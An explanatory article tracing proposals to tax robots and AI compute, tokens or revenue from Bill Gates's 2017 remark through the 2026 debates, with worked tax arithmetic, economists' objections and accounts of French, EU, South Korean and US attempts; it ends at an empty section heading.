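# From Bill Gates's 2017 robot tax to the 2026 compute tax

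## What is the difference between taxing robots and taxing compute?

A robot tax is a tax on machines that do work people used to do, while a compute tax is a tax on the processing power behind artificial intelligence. Delaney's *Bill Gates* (2017) reports that in February 2017 the Microsoft co-founder said a robot that takes over a factory worker's job should be taxed at a similar level to the worker. The remark drew wide attention but led to almost no legislation. In 2026 American politicians, economists and technology executives began to argue over taxes on AI's processing power, on its output and on its sellers' revenue, often for the reasons Gates had given. All these proposals start from a worry about machines taking over work, but they differ in what the government would tax and whom it would bill.

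Suppose an online shoe retailer replaces a customer service worker earning $50,000 a year with a subscription to an AI system. In an essay that Fortune (2026) covered in August, Gates put customer support among the first desk jobs to disappear. The wage stops, and so do the taxes on it. The retailer now pays a monthly bill to an AI supplier, which runs its model on specialised chips in a data centre that may belong to another company. The chips run for a certain time, use electricity and produce replies, which the supplier measures and bills in small units of text called tokens. The companies involved earn revenue, and perhaps profit. A government could levy a tax at any of these points.

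| What the government could tax | Usual name of the tax | Who would send the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The wage the retailer no longer pays | Payroll-tax equivalent, a form of robot tax | The retailer |
| The layoff | Layoff tax | The retailer |
| The machine, where there is one | Robot tax | The machine's owner or user |
| The chips | Chip tax or tariff, a form of compute tax | The importer or the data-centre operator |
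| The computing time | Compute tax | The data-centre operator |
| The electricity | Data-centre energy tax | The data-centre operator |
| The tokens | Token tax | The AI supplier |
| The supplier's revenue | AI revenue tax | The AI supplier |
| The profit | Corporate income tax or windfall profits tax | Whichever company made it |

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) gives a longer list, sorted by what the government would tax and who would pay. It includes options as specific as a water fee for data centres and a tax on driverless taxis. It puts robot taxes and layoff taxes under "automation taxes", which employers would pay, and the token tax under taxes on AI companies and products. None of the 34 options is called a "compute tax", although several would fit the name.

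### The basic terms

The tax base is what a government taxes, such as wages, profits, machines or computing time. Somebody has to be able to count it, which is harder than it sounds. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the think tank American Action Forum, asked, "What counts as one robot?"

A robot tax falls on owning, installing or using machines that do work people did. The term also covers withdrawing tax breaks for such machines. The shoe retailer has no robot on its premises, only a software subscription, so a robot tax would have to apply to the software or to the fall in the wage bill. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, treat a call centre that replaces its staff with chatbots as one of the easy cases, because lawmakers could tie the tax to the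 drop in payroll. A law firm that adopts AI and then hires fewer paralegals is a much harder case, since it has laid nobody off.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train AI models (build them from data) and run them. The usual measures are chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) and arithmetic operations. A compute tax falls on AI hardware or on the use of processing power. It therefore applies at the data centre rather than at the shoe retailer, and the same kind of chip there may be answering a complaint about a late parcel or screening candidate drugs.

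The main practical difference is that a robot tax requires the authorities to determine whether a machine has taken over somebody's work, while a compute tax does not. As a result, a compute tax also falls on computing that replaces nobody. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo made that complaint to the *Wall Street Journal*, with drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection as examples, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026).

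A token can be a word, part of a word or another piece of data that a model reads or produces. A token tax falls on the number of tokens or on their price. Digital Today reported that the investor Mark Cuban wants to charge less than 50 cents per million tokens. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggests a 10% surcharge on the supplier's price. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define token taxes as "usage-based surcharges on model inference applied at the point of sale", where inference means running a trained model.

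In the press, "compute tax" can mean nearly any of these. PYMNTS describes it as a levy on processing power and gives two versions, one that data-centre operators would pay and a token tax that businesses and consumers would pay according to the tokens they use. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, use the term only for a tax on the computing power used in training. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* applies it to every unit of computation and data processing that powers AI and robotics. The economist Brian Albrecht counts chip-hours, processing power and data-centre electricity as possible tax bases, and complains in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that the name "bundles two quite different proposals". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs avoids the ambiguity by using the term "FLOP tax", after the floating-point operation,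 a chip's basic arithmetic step.

From here on, "compute tax" means only a tax on AI hardware or on the use of processing power. "Token tax" means a tax on tokens, even if headlines called it something else, and "AI revenue tax" means a tax on what suppliers earn from selling AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested an AI revenue tax in 2025, a 3% levy on revenue from the use of models, according to The AI Daily Brief.

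### Some tax economics

**Payroll tax and expensing.** A payroll tax is a tax on wages that employer and employee both pay. In the United States it funds Social Security and Medicare, and each side pays 7.65% of most wages, so the shoe retailer and its worker together paid $7,650 a year. Expensing (also called 100% bonus depreciation) lets a business deduct the whole cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the year it buys it. Wamhoff and colleagues compare a company that pays $500,000 over ten years for a machine with one that pays an employee the same sum over the same period. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, either deduction saves $105,000. But the machine's buyer gets all of it in the first year, while the employer gets $10,500 a year, worth about $85,000 today at a 5% discount rate. This advantage depends on the ten-year loan, because a company that paid cash for the machine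 would deduct the cost as it spent the money, as it does with wages. The shoe retailer avoids the payroll tax but gains nothing from expensing, since it deducts its AI subscription month by month, like a salary. Any benefit from expensing goes to whoever bought the chips.

An **intermediate input** is something a business buys to produce something else. **Final consumption** is what people buy for their own use. Tokens can be either. The shoe retailer's tokens are an input to selling shoes, while those of a student who asks a chatbot for a recipe are final consumption. Taxes on inputs compound. Suppose a government puts a 10% tax on every sale of AI services. A developer sells $100 of tokens to a software company, which pays $110 with tax, adds $100 of its own work and sells the resulting support tool for $210 plus $21 tax. The government has collected $31 on $200 of output, because it taxed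 the tokens twice and also taxed its own first tax. For this reason the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, accept a token tax on consumers' chatbots but would exempt sales between businesses. They reject robot and compute taxes, at least for now, because these tax the equipment used in production.

An investor who could earn 6% elsewhere will not put $100 million into a data centre unless they expect it to earn at least $6 million a year. That $6 million is the normal return. If the data centre earns $15 million, economists call the remaining $9 million rent. A 50% tax on the rent takes $4.5 million and leaves $10.5 million, which is still more than the investor could earn elsewhere. If a weaker project would earn $8 million, a 50% tax on rent leaves its owner $7 million, and it goes ahead. A 50% tax on the whole return leaves $4 million, so nobody builds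 it. Korinek and Lockwood expect AI's rents to come from sources such as monopoly profits, unimproved land and datasets that no rival can replicate, and they concede that telling rent from normal return is difficult in practice. A tax per chip-hour ignores the distinction, so a highly profitable data centre owes the same amount per chip-hour as one that barely breaks even.

**Incidence.** The incidence of a tax is who ends up poorer because of it once prices and wages have adjusted. That may not be the company that sends the payment to the government. If Congress taxes the AI supplier, the supplier can raise its price to the shoe retailer, who can raise the price of shoes. If the retailer would rather cancel than pay more, the supplier has to absorb the tax itself. In general, the burden falls on whoever finds it hardest to go elsewhere. Politicians tend to gloss over this. A spokesperson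 for Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, told Bloomberg Tax by email that Steyer's token tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers", according to Bloomberg Government. That describes who would send the payment, but consumers might still bear the burden, and Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, expects they would.

### Three aims

People who want to tax robots or compute want up to three things from the tax, and Gates wanted all of them in 2017.

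One aim is to replace lost revenue. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, counting retirement income as labour income. Payroll taxes bring in some 36% of revenue and individual income taxes 49%, with only about a fifth of individual income taxes coming from business and investment income. The Congressional Budget Office expects $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from corporate taxes, Bloomberg Government reports. If wages shrink and profits grow, income shifts from a heavily taxed category to a lightly taxed one. Gates's later version of the idea, described in The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026), responds to this concern by defining a unit of labour and charging the same payroll tax on it whether a person or a machine does the work.

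Another aim is to slow automation down, so that workers and towns have time to adjust. Gates wrote in August 2026 that a tax on AI tokens and robots "would slow the rush away from human labor a little" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). Gordon and Patel point out that slowing AI conflicts with raising money from it. A tax high enough to stop the shoe retailer from switching collects nothing from the AI supplier, and a tax can raise a lot only if most businesses still switch. The conflict is a little milder than this suggests, because a retailer that keeps its worker also keeps paying the $7,650, though a new tax that raises little still can't fund much itself.

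The remaining aim is to help people who lose work, through cash, training or new jobs. Raising revenue does not guarantee this, because money that covers a shortfall in the general budget may never reach them. Weinberg would put the proceeds in a fund legally reserved for displaced workers. Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill would take a public stake in AI companies and distribute money directly to Americans, while Representative Greg Casar's August bill would tax AI more narrowly and fund specific uses, according to Thomson Reuters.

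None of this spending requires a tax on AI. Gordon and Patel think better taxation of capital income in general would do more. Casar argues, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, that receipts from an AI tax would grow with unemployment, so the money would arrive when workers needed it. That holds only if AI sales and job losses rise together, but they may not, because AI can spread quickly through uses that don't eliminate jobs.

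### Outline of events, 2017 to 2026

- **February 2017:** Gates proposes taxing robots that replace workers.
- **16 February 2017:** The European Parliament rejects a tax on robot owners.
- **December 2017:** Congress allows full expensing of equipment.
- **2024:** Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, calls for a tax on AI across Europe.
- **2025:** Amodei floats a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models.
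- **July 2025:** Congress makes full expensing permanent.
- **8 January 2026:** Korinek and Lockwood publish their framework for taxing AI.
- **March 2026:** Irwin and colleagues publish their case for token taxes.
- **April 2026:** OpenAI suggests that governments explore taxes on automated labour.
- **April 2026:** Weinberg proposes a 10% surcharge on token charges.
- **May 2026:** The *Wall Street Journal* reports growing interest in a compute tax.
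- **May 2026:** Cuban proposes a federal token tax.
- **June 2026:** Sanders introduces the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act.
- **6 August 2026:** Senator Ron Wyden proposes an excise tax on data centres and limits on their tax benefits.
- **August 2026:** Casar proposes the AI Tax and Work Protection Act.
- **August 2026:** Gates calls for taxes on AI tokens and robots.
- **29 September 2026:** Gates proposes equal payroll tax on human and machine labour in an interview with Ezra Klein.
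- **October 2026:** Ramzanali publishes a list of 34 possible AI taxes.

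## What did Bill Gates propose in 2017, and how did economists answer?

The business news site Quartz published its interview with Gates on 17 February 2017, a day after the European Parliament voted down a tax on robot owners. Delaney, the site's editor, asked about paying for retraining with a tax on installing robots in factories. Gates answered with the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work. The government collects income tax and Social Security tax on that worker's pay, he said, and if a robot does the same job, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level".

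Delaney then asked whether such a tax could avoid discouraging innovation. Gates didn't claim that it could, and thought governments should be willing to slow adoption somewhat. He expected machines to become good enough at warehouse work, driving and room cleaning at roughly the same time, within 20 years. Slower adoption would give governments time to find out which communities were suffering most and which transition programmes worked. He preferred a tax to a ban, and worried that if people were more afraid of innovation than enthusiastic about it, they would fail to shape it well.

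He wanted the freed workers to look after elderly people, teach smaller classes and help children with special needs. He said these jobs need human empathy and too few people do them. Government would have to organise the shift, because business couldn't. He wasn't proposing to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, though some readers thought he was. Ten days later, in a Reddit question-and-answer session reported by the basic-income network BIEN, Gates said that even the United States wasn't rich enough to let people stop working.

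Gates left most of the design open and named no rate. He told Quartz that people should start discussing "exactly how you'd do it, measure it". He said some of the money could come from the profits that labour-saving machines generate, and some from "some type of robot tax". He didn't think the robot companies would be outraged, which suggests that he had the makers in mind, although Delaney had asked about the factory. Morris (2017), in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, took him to mean owners or makers. Gates also didn't define a robot, and asked "what do you call that?" about self-service ordering in restaurants.

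### How much would the robot owe?

In 2017, a single worker with a salary of $50,000 and no other income paid $3,825 in payroll tax, and the employer paid the same amount. The rates, listed in the Social Security Administration's *2017 Social Security/SSI/Medicare Information* (2017), are the same as today's. The IRS's *In 2017, Some Tax Benefits Increase Slightly Due to Inflation Adjustments* gives a standard deduction of $6,350 and a personal exemption of $4,050, which left $39,600 of the salary taxable. At that year's federal rates (10% on the first $9,325, 15% up to $37,950 and 25% on the rest), the worker owed $5,639 in income tax. A married worker with the same salary whose spouse earned nothing owed $3,448. Because a robot has no marital status, a robot tax based on these figures would need a rule for choosing between them.

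A tax on the extra profit, by contrast, depends on what the robot costs. Replacing the worker saves the employer $53,825 a year, the salary plus the employer's payroll tax. If the robot costs $30,000 a year to own and run, profit rises by $23,825, and the tax is $8,339 at the 35% federal rate that large companies paid in 2017. If the robot costs $50,000 a year, profit rises by only $3,825 and the tax is $1,339.

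| What "a similar level" could mean | First year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's half of the payroll tax | $3,825 | $38,250 |
| Income tax of a married worker with a non-earning spouse | $3,448 | $34,475 |
| Income tax of a single worker | $5,639 | $56,388 |
| Both halves of the payroll tax | $7,650 | $76,500 |
| Single worker's income tax and both halves of the payroll tax | $13,289 | $132,888 |
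| The same $13,289, charged once at installation | $13,289 | $13,289 |
| Corporate tax on the extra profit, robot costing $30,000 a year | $8,339 | $83,388 |
| Corporate tax on the extra profit, robot costing $50,000 a year | $1,339 | $13,388 |

*The ten-year column holds the salary and the 2017 tax rules constant.*

The highest bill is about ten times the lowest, both in the first year and over ten years. Morris read Gates as meaning only the worker's income taxes, but Gates's own list, "income tax, social security tax, all those things", fits the $13,289 figure better. Every figure also assumes that one robot replaces one worker. If a robot replaces three and the authorities don't know it, they will undercharge by two thirds.

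The corporate tax rows needed no new law, since the ordinary corporate tax already applied to the extra profit. Bruegel's *Taxing robots?* (2017), a review of economists' reactions, reports a related complaint from Izabella Kaminska of the *Financial Times*. She thought that a call for a robot income tax was really a call for a higher corporate tax or a wealth tax, and that Gates had forgotten the usual arguments against those taxes because the capital in question now looked a bit like a person.

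The same arithmetic limits Gates's spending plan. A carer on $50,000 costs a public employer $53,825 a year, so even on the fullest reading, paying for one carer would take the tax from four robots, or three if we count the tax the carer pays back. The other displaced workers would have to find jobs without help from the fund. Nothing would be left to replace the tax revenue lost from the general budget, which was Gates's first reason for the tax. That loss would be smaller if most of those workers soon found other jobs at similar pay.

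### Which machines would count?

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, gave the best-known reply in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (2017). He agreed with Gates that job losses were a grave problem but saw no logic in blaming robots for them. He argued that airport kiosks that print boarding passes, word processors and mobile banking also destroy jobs, as do vaccines, which leave doctors and nurses with fewer patients. He doubted that Congress or any panel of experts could separate labour-saving activities from labour-enhancing ones, and doubted even more that the Internal Revenue Service could apply the distinction.

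The first objection, that robots are an arbitrary target, applies only to a tax on objects called robots. If Congress taxes the mechanical arm and not the kiosk, it favours one way of replacing people over another, and a broader tax would solve the problem. The second objection is that the government would have to distinguish machines that replace workers from those that don't, which Summers thought nobody could do. This applies to any tax that depends on what a machine does to jobs, including a tax on software that replaces office staff. A tax on all equipment or all computing wouldn't require that distinction.

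In *Would Bill Gates's proposed robot tax help workers?*, Yifan Powers of the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, gave a better example than any of Summers's. Washing machines put many launderers out of work, but they also helped millions of women to take paid jobs. Whether the machines saved labour or enhanced it depends on whose labour one counts and over how many years. Tax officials lack information, but even one who knew everything about washing machines in 1950 could not have correctly classified them as just one or the other.

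Powers also objected that the tax would break with the way the United States treats business investment. A company normally deducts the cost of its equipment from taxable profit as the equipment loses value, whereas Gates would tax some equipment extra. This objection is weaker, because buyers of heavy trucks already pay a 12% federal excise tax and still deduct the cost of the truck. But Congress could define a heavy truck by its weight, and there is no obvious equivalent for a robot.

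Yanis Varoufakis (2017), in *Taxing robots won't work, says Yanis Varoufakis*, asked what wage the robot's tax would be measured against. The economist, a former Greek finance minister, imagined a farmer called Luke who replaces his harvester driver, Ken, with a robot called Nexus. Nexus earns nothing, so the only way to charge income tax on its work is to use Ken's last salary as a reference. Varoufakis saw three problems with this:

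- Ken's pay would have changed over the years, and nobody can know by how much. If it would have grown by 3% a year from $50,000, it would be about $67,200 after ten years, and the payroll tax on it would be $10,281 instead of $7,650. Luke would have every reason to argue that farm wages were about to fall.
- Some robots will do jobs that no human ever did, so there is no salary to refer to.
- The harvester is a machine too, and it displaced far more people than Nexus did. It is hard to justify taxing one and not the other.

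The second problem is that a tax based on jobs lost misses companies that never hired anyone, whether they use robots or chatbots. Suppose an old warehouse replaces 200 packers with robots while a rival opens next door with robots from the first day. The old warehouse owes tax on 200 reference salaries and the new one owes nothing, though the two now run in the same way.

Varoufakis then considered taxing the robot once, when Luke buys it. This removes the need for a reference salary, but manufacturers would build the robot into the harvester, and nobody could then tax it separately. Lawmakers would have to drop the tax or extend it to all capital goods, which Varoufakis expected would cause an uproar. This objection to taxing objects would apply less to a tax on chip-hours, because the computing still has to run on a chip somewhere, though a chip inside the harvester would be much harder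 to meter than one in a data centre.

Varoufakis proposed a "universal basic dividend" instead. Companies would put a fixed share of each new stock issue into a public trust, which would divide the returns equally among all citizens. He described this as involving no new tax, but a company that has to hand over shares gives up part of its future profits, much as it would under a tax. The scheme does avoid the need to define a robot, and Senator Sanders's 2026 bill uses the same idea of public ownership.

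### Would the tax hurt the people it was meant to help?

Summers also thought the tax would make the country poorer, and wrote that it risked being "protectionism against progress". He asked readers to imagine that 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop anyone from building them, and he argued that society would do better to take the extra output and use other taxes to protect the displaced workers. Foreign trade also raises total output while hurting some workers, and economists usually recommend compensating those workers instead of imposing tariffs.

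The strength of Summers's objection depends on the tax rate. Suppose everyone in his example earns $50,000 and the robots last a year. The 100 workers cost their employer about $5.4 million, the robots cost $2.7 million to build, and a tax of $13,289 for each worker replaced adds $1.3 million. The employer still saves $1.4 million by automating. A tax "at a similar level," as Gates proposed, would stop only the machines that save the employer little, those costing between $40,536 and $53,825 a year for each worker replaced. The saving lost per worker would be at most the amount of the tax. Summers is therefore right that output would be lower, but because the robots in his example halve the cost of the work, the loss looks larger than the one Gates's tax would cause. Gates accepted such a loss in his August 2026 essay, writing that a richer society could afford "a little inefficiency" to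 keep people employed, as Pringle reported. Economists have used formal models to work out more exactly when the loss is worth accepting.

Summers had two more arguments, which apply to automation taxes of every kind. The first was that rivals copy good inventions, so inventors keep only a small part of the benefit they create, and governments therefore have as much reason to subsidise new technology as to tax it. This argument is stronger for a company developing a new robot than for one buying more of a standard model. The second was that taxes on technology push production abroad. That is a real risk for a car factory, but not for a restaurant, which has to prepare food near its customers. According to Bruegel, the economist Tyler Cowen had a similar worry that employers who give up robots may spend money on energy and transport to bring goods in from elsewhere instead of going back to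 local workers.

In *No, Robots Should Not Be Taxed* (2017), Robert Seamans, who teaches management at New York University, questioned whether robots and workers compete. He pointed out that robots sometimes complement workers, making them more useful and so more worth hiring. In those cases, a robot tax would reduce hiring and slow wage growth. Evidence available in 2017 gave this some support. Powers cited a paper by Georg Graetz of Uppsala University that found industrial robots had no significant effect on the total hours worked in a country. But total hours can hold steady while particular people lose a great deal. Powers also mentioned that the American steel industry lost 75% of its workforce between 1962 and 2005. Forecasts were little help, since one put 54% of jobs in the European Union at risk from computers, while another found that only 9% of jobs in 21 rich countries could be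 automated.

In *Tax not the robots*, a later article for the Brookings Institution, Seamans added that the definition of a robot would decide which industries suffered. Manufacturing would probably pay the most, because robots are easier to identify there. He also described Japanese prefectures that subsidise nursing homes to adopt robots, a sensible policy if the robots help staff to do their jobs. Gates hoped to move displaced workers into elder care, among other fields, so a tax on every robot would have raised costs in a sector he wanted to expand.

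If Seamans is right about complements, a compute tax has the same problem, as does any tax on machines that applies regardless of what happens to the staff. The problem is much smaller for a tax that applies only when a company's payroll falls.

The Yale economist Robert Shiller (2017), in *Taxing robots?*, came closest to defending Gates. He argued that when many people in a town can no longer support a family, the whole community suffers, and an employer deciding whether to buy a robot has no reason to consider that. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and a tax is a common remedy, as with alcohol. Shiller also cited a 1927 paper by Frank Ramsey, who argued that a government does the least damage by taxing all activities at differing rates. On this view, it would be odd to assume that the right rate for robots is exactly zero.

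Shiller's main argument was political. Summers wanted to let output grow and then redistribute it, but Shiller doubted that the redistribution would happen or last. Governments usually raise taxes on high incomes only in wartime and lower them afterwards, and many people, including some recipients, find handouts demeaning. A tax on robots might be easier to accept. Shiller wanted a moderate, perhaps temporary tax to fund wage insurance for people who have to change careers.

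This is a fair answer to Summers, who assumed that the winners would compensate the losers. But Shiller had poor evidence that a robot tax was popular. He conceded that the public reaction to the European proposal had been "overwhelmingly negative", with Gates as the notable exception. The comparison with alcohol is also incomplete. A robot that displaces nobody harms no town, so a tax aimed at the externality needs to separate the robots that displace people from those that don't, and Shiller didn't say how to do that.

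### Benoît Hamon's campaign in France

On 29 January 2017, almost three weeks before Gates's Quartz interview, former education minister Benoît Hamon won the French Socialist Party's presidential nomination with a programme that included a robot tax. Milner (2017) explained in *Universal basic income and a tax on robots* that Hamon expected automation to leave fewer jobs and weaker protection for workers. Gates, by contrast, hoped to move people into other work. Hamon also wanted shorter working hours and a means-tested "universal" income of €600 a month, which might later rise to €750.

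Hamon's first version of the tax had a cleverer base than anything in Gates's interview. Vice's *A French Presidential Candidate Wants to Tax Robots to Save Human Workers* translated his campaign website, which proposed charging social contributions (the French equivalent of payroll tax) on all of a company's added value, not only on wages. Added value is what a company earns from sales minus what it pays other companies for supplies, and it goes mainly to wages and profits. Suppose a factory has €1 million of added value, of which €700,000 is wages. A 20% contribution on wages raises €140,000. If robots then cut the wage bill to €400,000 and profits rise by the same amount, the contribution falls to €80,000. A 14% contribution on added value raises €140,000 in both cases.

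This version needs no definition of a robot and no reference salary, so most of what Summers, Powers and Varoufakis wrote about definitions doesn't apply to it. But it is hardly a robot tax, because a profitable wine merchant with almost no machinery would pay it too. The objection that taxing capital discourages investment still applies, and to more companies than before.

By the time the think tank Institut Montaigne assessed Hamon's programme, his proposed robot tax exempted any company whose workforce was growing. The exemption partly meets Seamans's objection, since a company whose robots lead it to hire more people pays nothing. But headcount is only a rough guide to whether robots are replacing workers. A retailer could automate its warehouses, hire more sales staff and owe nothing, while a manufacturer that cut staff because it had lost customers would be taxed on robots that had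 replaced nobody. Institut Montaigne's *Programme de Benoit Hamon* (2017) noted that the exemption would spare a large share of the companies Hamon wanted to tax.

The think tank estimated that the programme would add €104 billion a year in spending, including about €39 billion for the universal income, and €21.6 billion in revenue. The robot tax was supposed to pay for retraining and part of the universal income. The think tank included no revenue from it because Hamon hadn't specified how to calculate the tax. Hamon finished fifth in the first round in April, with about 6% of the vote.

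## What did governments do with the robot tax, and why did it stall?

Hamon was defeated before he could put his tax to a parliament. The European Parliament had voted on the idea two months earlier, but its members rejected a proposal much more limited than a tax.

### The vote in Strasbourg

Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, led the Parliament's work on civil law rules for robots. Most of it concerned who should pay when a robot hurts somebody. Her first version, *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (Delvaux, 2016), did not propose a robot tax. It suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figures for tax and social security. Delvaux also wanted member states to consider a basic income.

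The reporting rule would have been hard to follow. Suppose a robot welds a car door and a worker fits it. The car can't be sold without both steps, so the whole sale could be credited to either one, and any split between them is a convention. A tax on the robot's share would depend on that convention.

By January 2017, a possible tax had replaced the reporting rule. Delvaux's (2017) *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* called for examining whether to tax the work robots do or charge a fee for their use and upkeep. The money would support and retrain people who had lost their jobs. This proposal was in recital K, one of the statements that precede the recommendations. Delvaux named no rate and did not say who would pay. The Legal Affairs Committee approved the report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to EACCNY's *Robots*.

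The committee also asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to define a "smart robot". The committee suggested criteria including some physical form and an ability to adapt to the surroundings. These made sense for deciding who is liable for an accident, but would have worked badly for a tax. A welding arm that repeats the same programmed movement may have replaced several welders, but it doesn't adapt to its surroundings, and a chatbot might not meet the requirement for a physical form.

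The plenary debate took place on 15 February, and the transcript is in the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017). Delvaux didn't mention the robot tax in her opening speech, but she asked for a debate on a universal income and new ways to pay for it. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who later became prime minister, said a robot tax would "simply kill innovation and drive the engineers developing robots elsewhere", and that Europe would then use robots other people had invented. Michał Boni, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), thought it was the wrong time for new taxes and preferred programmes to help workers adjust.

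Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, pointed out that the EU was putting €700 million into a robotics research partnership. A tax would have worked against that partnership. He also cited a 2015 finding by the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation, that companies using many robots were less likely to move production to low-wage countries.

The liberals and the EPP had asked for a separate vote on recital K, which let members delete it and still support the rest of the report. They did so the next day by 302 votes to 288, with 22 abstentions, according to the minutes in the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017). The vote split largely along party lines:

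- Every socialist and Green member who took part in the roll call voted for the recital or, in a few cases, was absent from the list. None voted against it.
- The EPP voted against it by 174 to 7, the liberals by 53 to 8 and the conservative ECR group by 53 to 3.
- Of the 22 abstentions, 19 came from the far-right ENF group, mostly from members of France's National Front.

Those 19 could have changed the result. In the next vote, 18 of them supported recital L, a warning that robotics might concentrate wealth and influence in a few hands, and it passed 309 to 301. If the same 18 had backed recital K, it would have passed 306 to 302. Recital K lost by 14 votes, so New Atlas's description of the tax as "roundly rejected" is misleading.

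Earlier in the same session, members had voted 328 to 286 against a call to debate tax systems and a possible basic income. il manifesto's *European Parliament* treated this as a vote on a basic income paid for by a robot tax, but the minutes list the two votes separately.

The resolution as a whole passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), instead gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The minutes list those figures for a vote on a single term in recital AD, about whether makers and owners could be held "strictly" liable for what a robot does. Whoever wrote the summary seems to have copied the wrong line.

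Delvaux blamed "the coalition of the right" in a tweet quoted in Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017). The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, welcomed the result. It told Reuters that a robot tax would have had a "very negative impact on competitiveness and employment" (Prodhan, *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots, Including Self-Driving Cars*). The federation pointed to the German car industry, which had many robots and many workers. That is weak evidence, because a car maker with rising sales will buy robots and hire people whether or not robots replace workers.

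Adopting recital K would have changed little at first, because the resolution was only a recommendation and every member government must agree to EU tax laws. But it would have given supporters an official request to cite. The final text asked the Commission only to monitor job trends and the effects on social security.

### South Korea's smaller tax break

In August 2017 the South Korean government announced a change that newspapers soon called the world's first robot tax. Companies could already subtract part of their spending on productivity-enhancing equipment, including automation, from their corporate tax bill. The change cut that share from 3% to 1% for large companies and from 5% to 3% for mid-sized ones, and left it at 7% for small ones.

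Before the change, a large company that spent 1 billion won on robots got 30 million won back. Afterwards it got 10 million back, so the robots cost it about 2% more. The cut counts as a "robot tax" in the broad sense, which includes withdrawing tax breaks. But a company that bought a robot still paid less tax than one that didn't, and the government set aside no money for displaced workers. The same package raised the top corporate tax rate from 22% to 25%, which suggests the government mainly wanted revenue from large companies.

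In 2019, with business investment falling, the government raised the rates for a year to 2%, 5% and 10%, which gave small companies more than they had received before 2017. South Korea already had more robots per factory worker than any other country, and the IFR's count rose from 631 per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2016 to 1,012 in 2023. These figures can't show what effect the cut had, since nobody knows how many robots companies would have bought without it, but a 2% rise in cost for some buyers was unlikely to make much difference.

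### American campaigns

Jane Kim, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, took up Gates's idea in 2017. That August she launched a campaign called the Jobs of the Future Fund to explore a California-wide tax on employers that replaced workers with machines. The money might have paid for retraining, free community college or a basic income. No measure reached the ballot, and Kim came third in the city's June 2018 mayoral election.

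Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York and a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, offered a more specific plan in a September 2019 essay for *Wired*. Large companies that automated jobs away without providing adequate replacements would pay five years of payroll tax up front for each job. A new federal agency would issue permits for automation that displaced workers. He also wanted to close tax breaks that encouraged such automation.

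Five years of payroll tax on a worker earning $50,000 comes to $38,250, or $19,125 if the plan counts only the employer's half. A company that automated the job would save $53,825 a year before paying for the machine. If the machine cost $30,000 a year, the remaining savings would cover the $38,250 charge in about 19 months. The plan would therefore have delayed some automation and stopped the least profitable projects.

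The tax would have fallen on lost jobs, so it didn't need a definition of a robot, but the agency would still have had to decide whether a machine or poor sales had caused a layoff. De Blasio left the race on 20 September, about two weeks after his essay appeared, so nobody had to work out the details.

Andrew Yang, who built his campaign for the same nomination on the threat of automation, proposed a 10% value-added tax instead. Each business would pay it on its sales minus its purchases from other businesses, and the revenue would help pay every adult $1,000 a month. Yang argued that large technology companies were good at avoiding taxes on profits and would find this one harder to avoid.

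Yang's value-added tax would not have slowed automation. Suppose a shop can pay a worker $50,000 or buy a machine for $50,000 plus $5,000 in value-added tax. The shop can reclaim the $5,000, so the two cost the same, and it owes the same tax on its sales either way. Any advantage the machine has from other taxes, such as payroll tax, remains. Yang gave up one of Gates's aims, slowing automation, but his tax didn't require anyone to define a robot or count lost jobs, and it had a far larger base. His campaign expected it to raise about $800 billion a year, though paying $12,000 a year to some 236 million adults would have cost about $2.8 trillion before any savings on other benefits. Yang withdrew from the presidential race in February 2020.

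The robot tax came back in October 2025, in a report by the minority staff of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, where Bernie Sanders was the senior member on the Democratic side. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. It recommended a 32-hour work week, profit-sharing, and a robot tax on large corporations, with the tax revenue going to harmed workers.

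The estimate, about 60% of all American jobs, was a poor basis for a tax. The staff had asked ChatGPT to judge from job descriptions how much of each occupation machines could do. That is a guess about what is technically possible, but employers may find automation too expensive or customers may dislike it. Sanders left the recommendation out of his June 2026 bill and chose public ownership instead.

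### Did industrial robots reduce employment?

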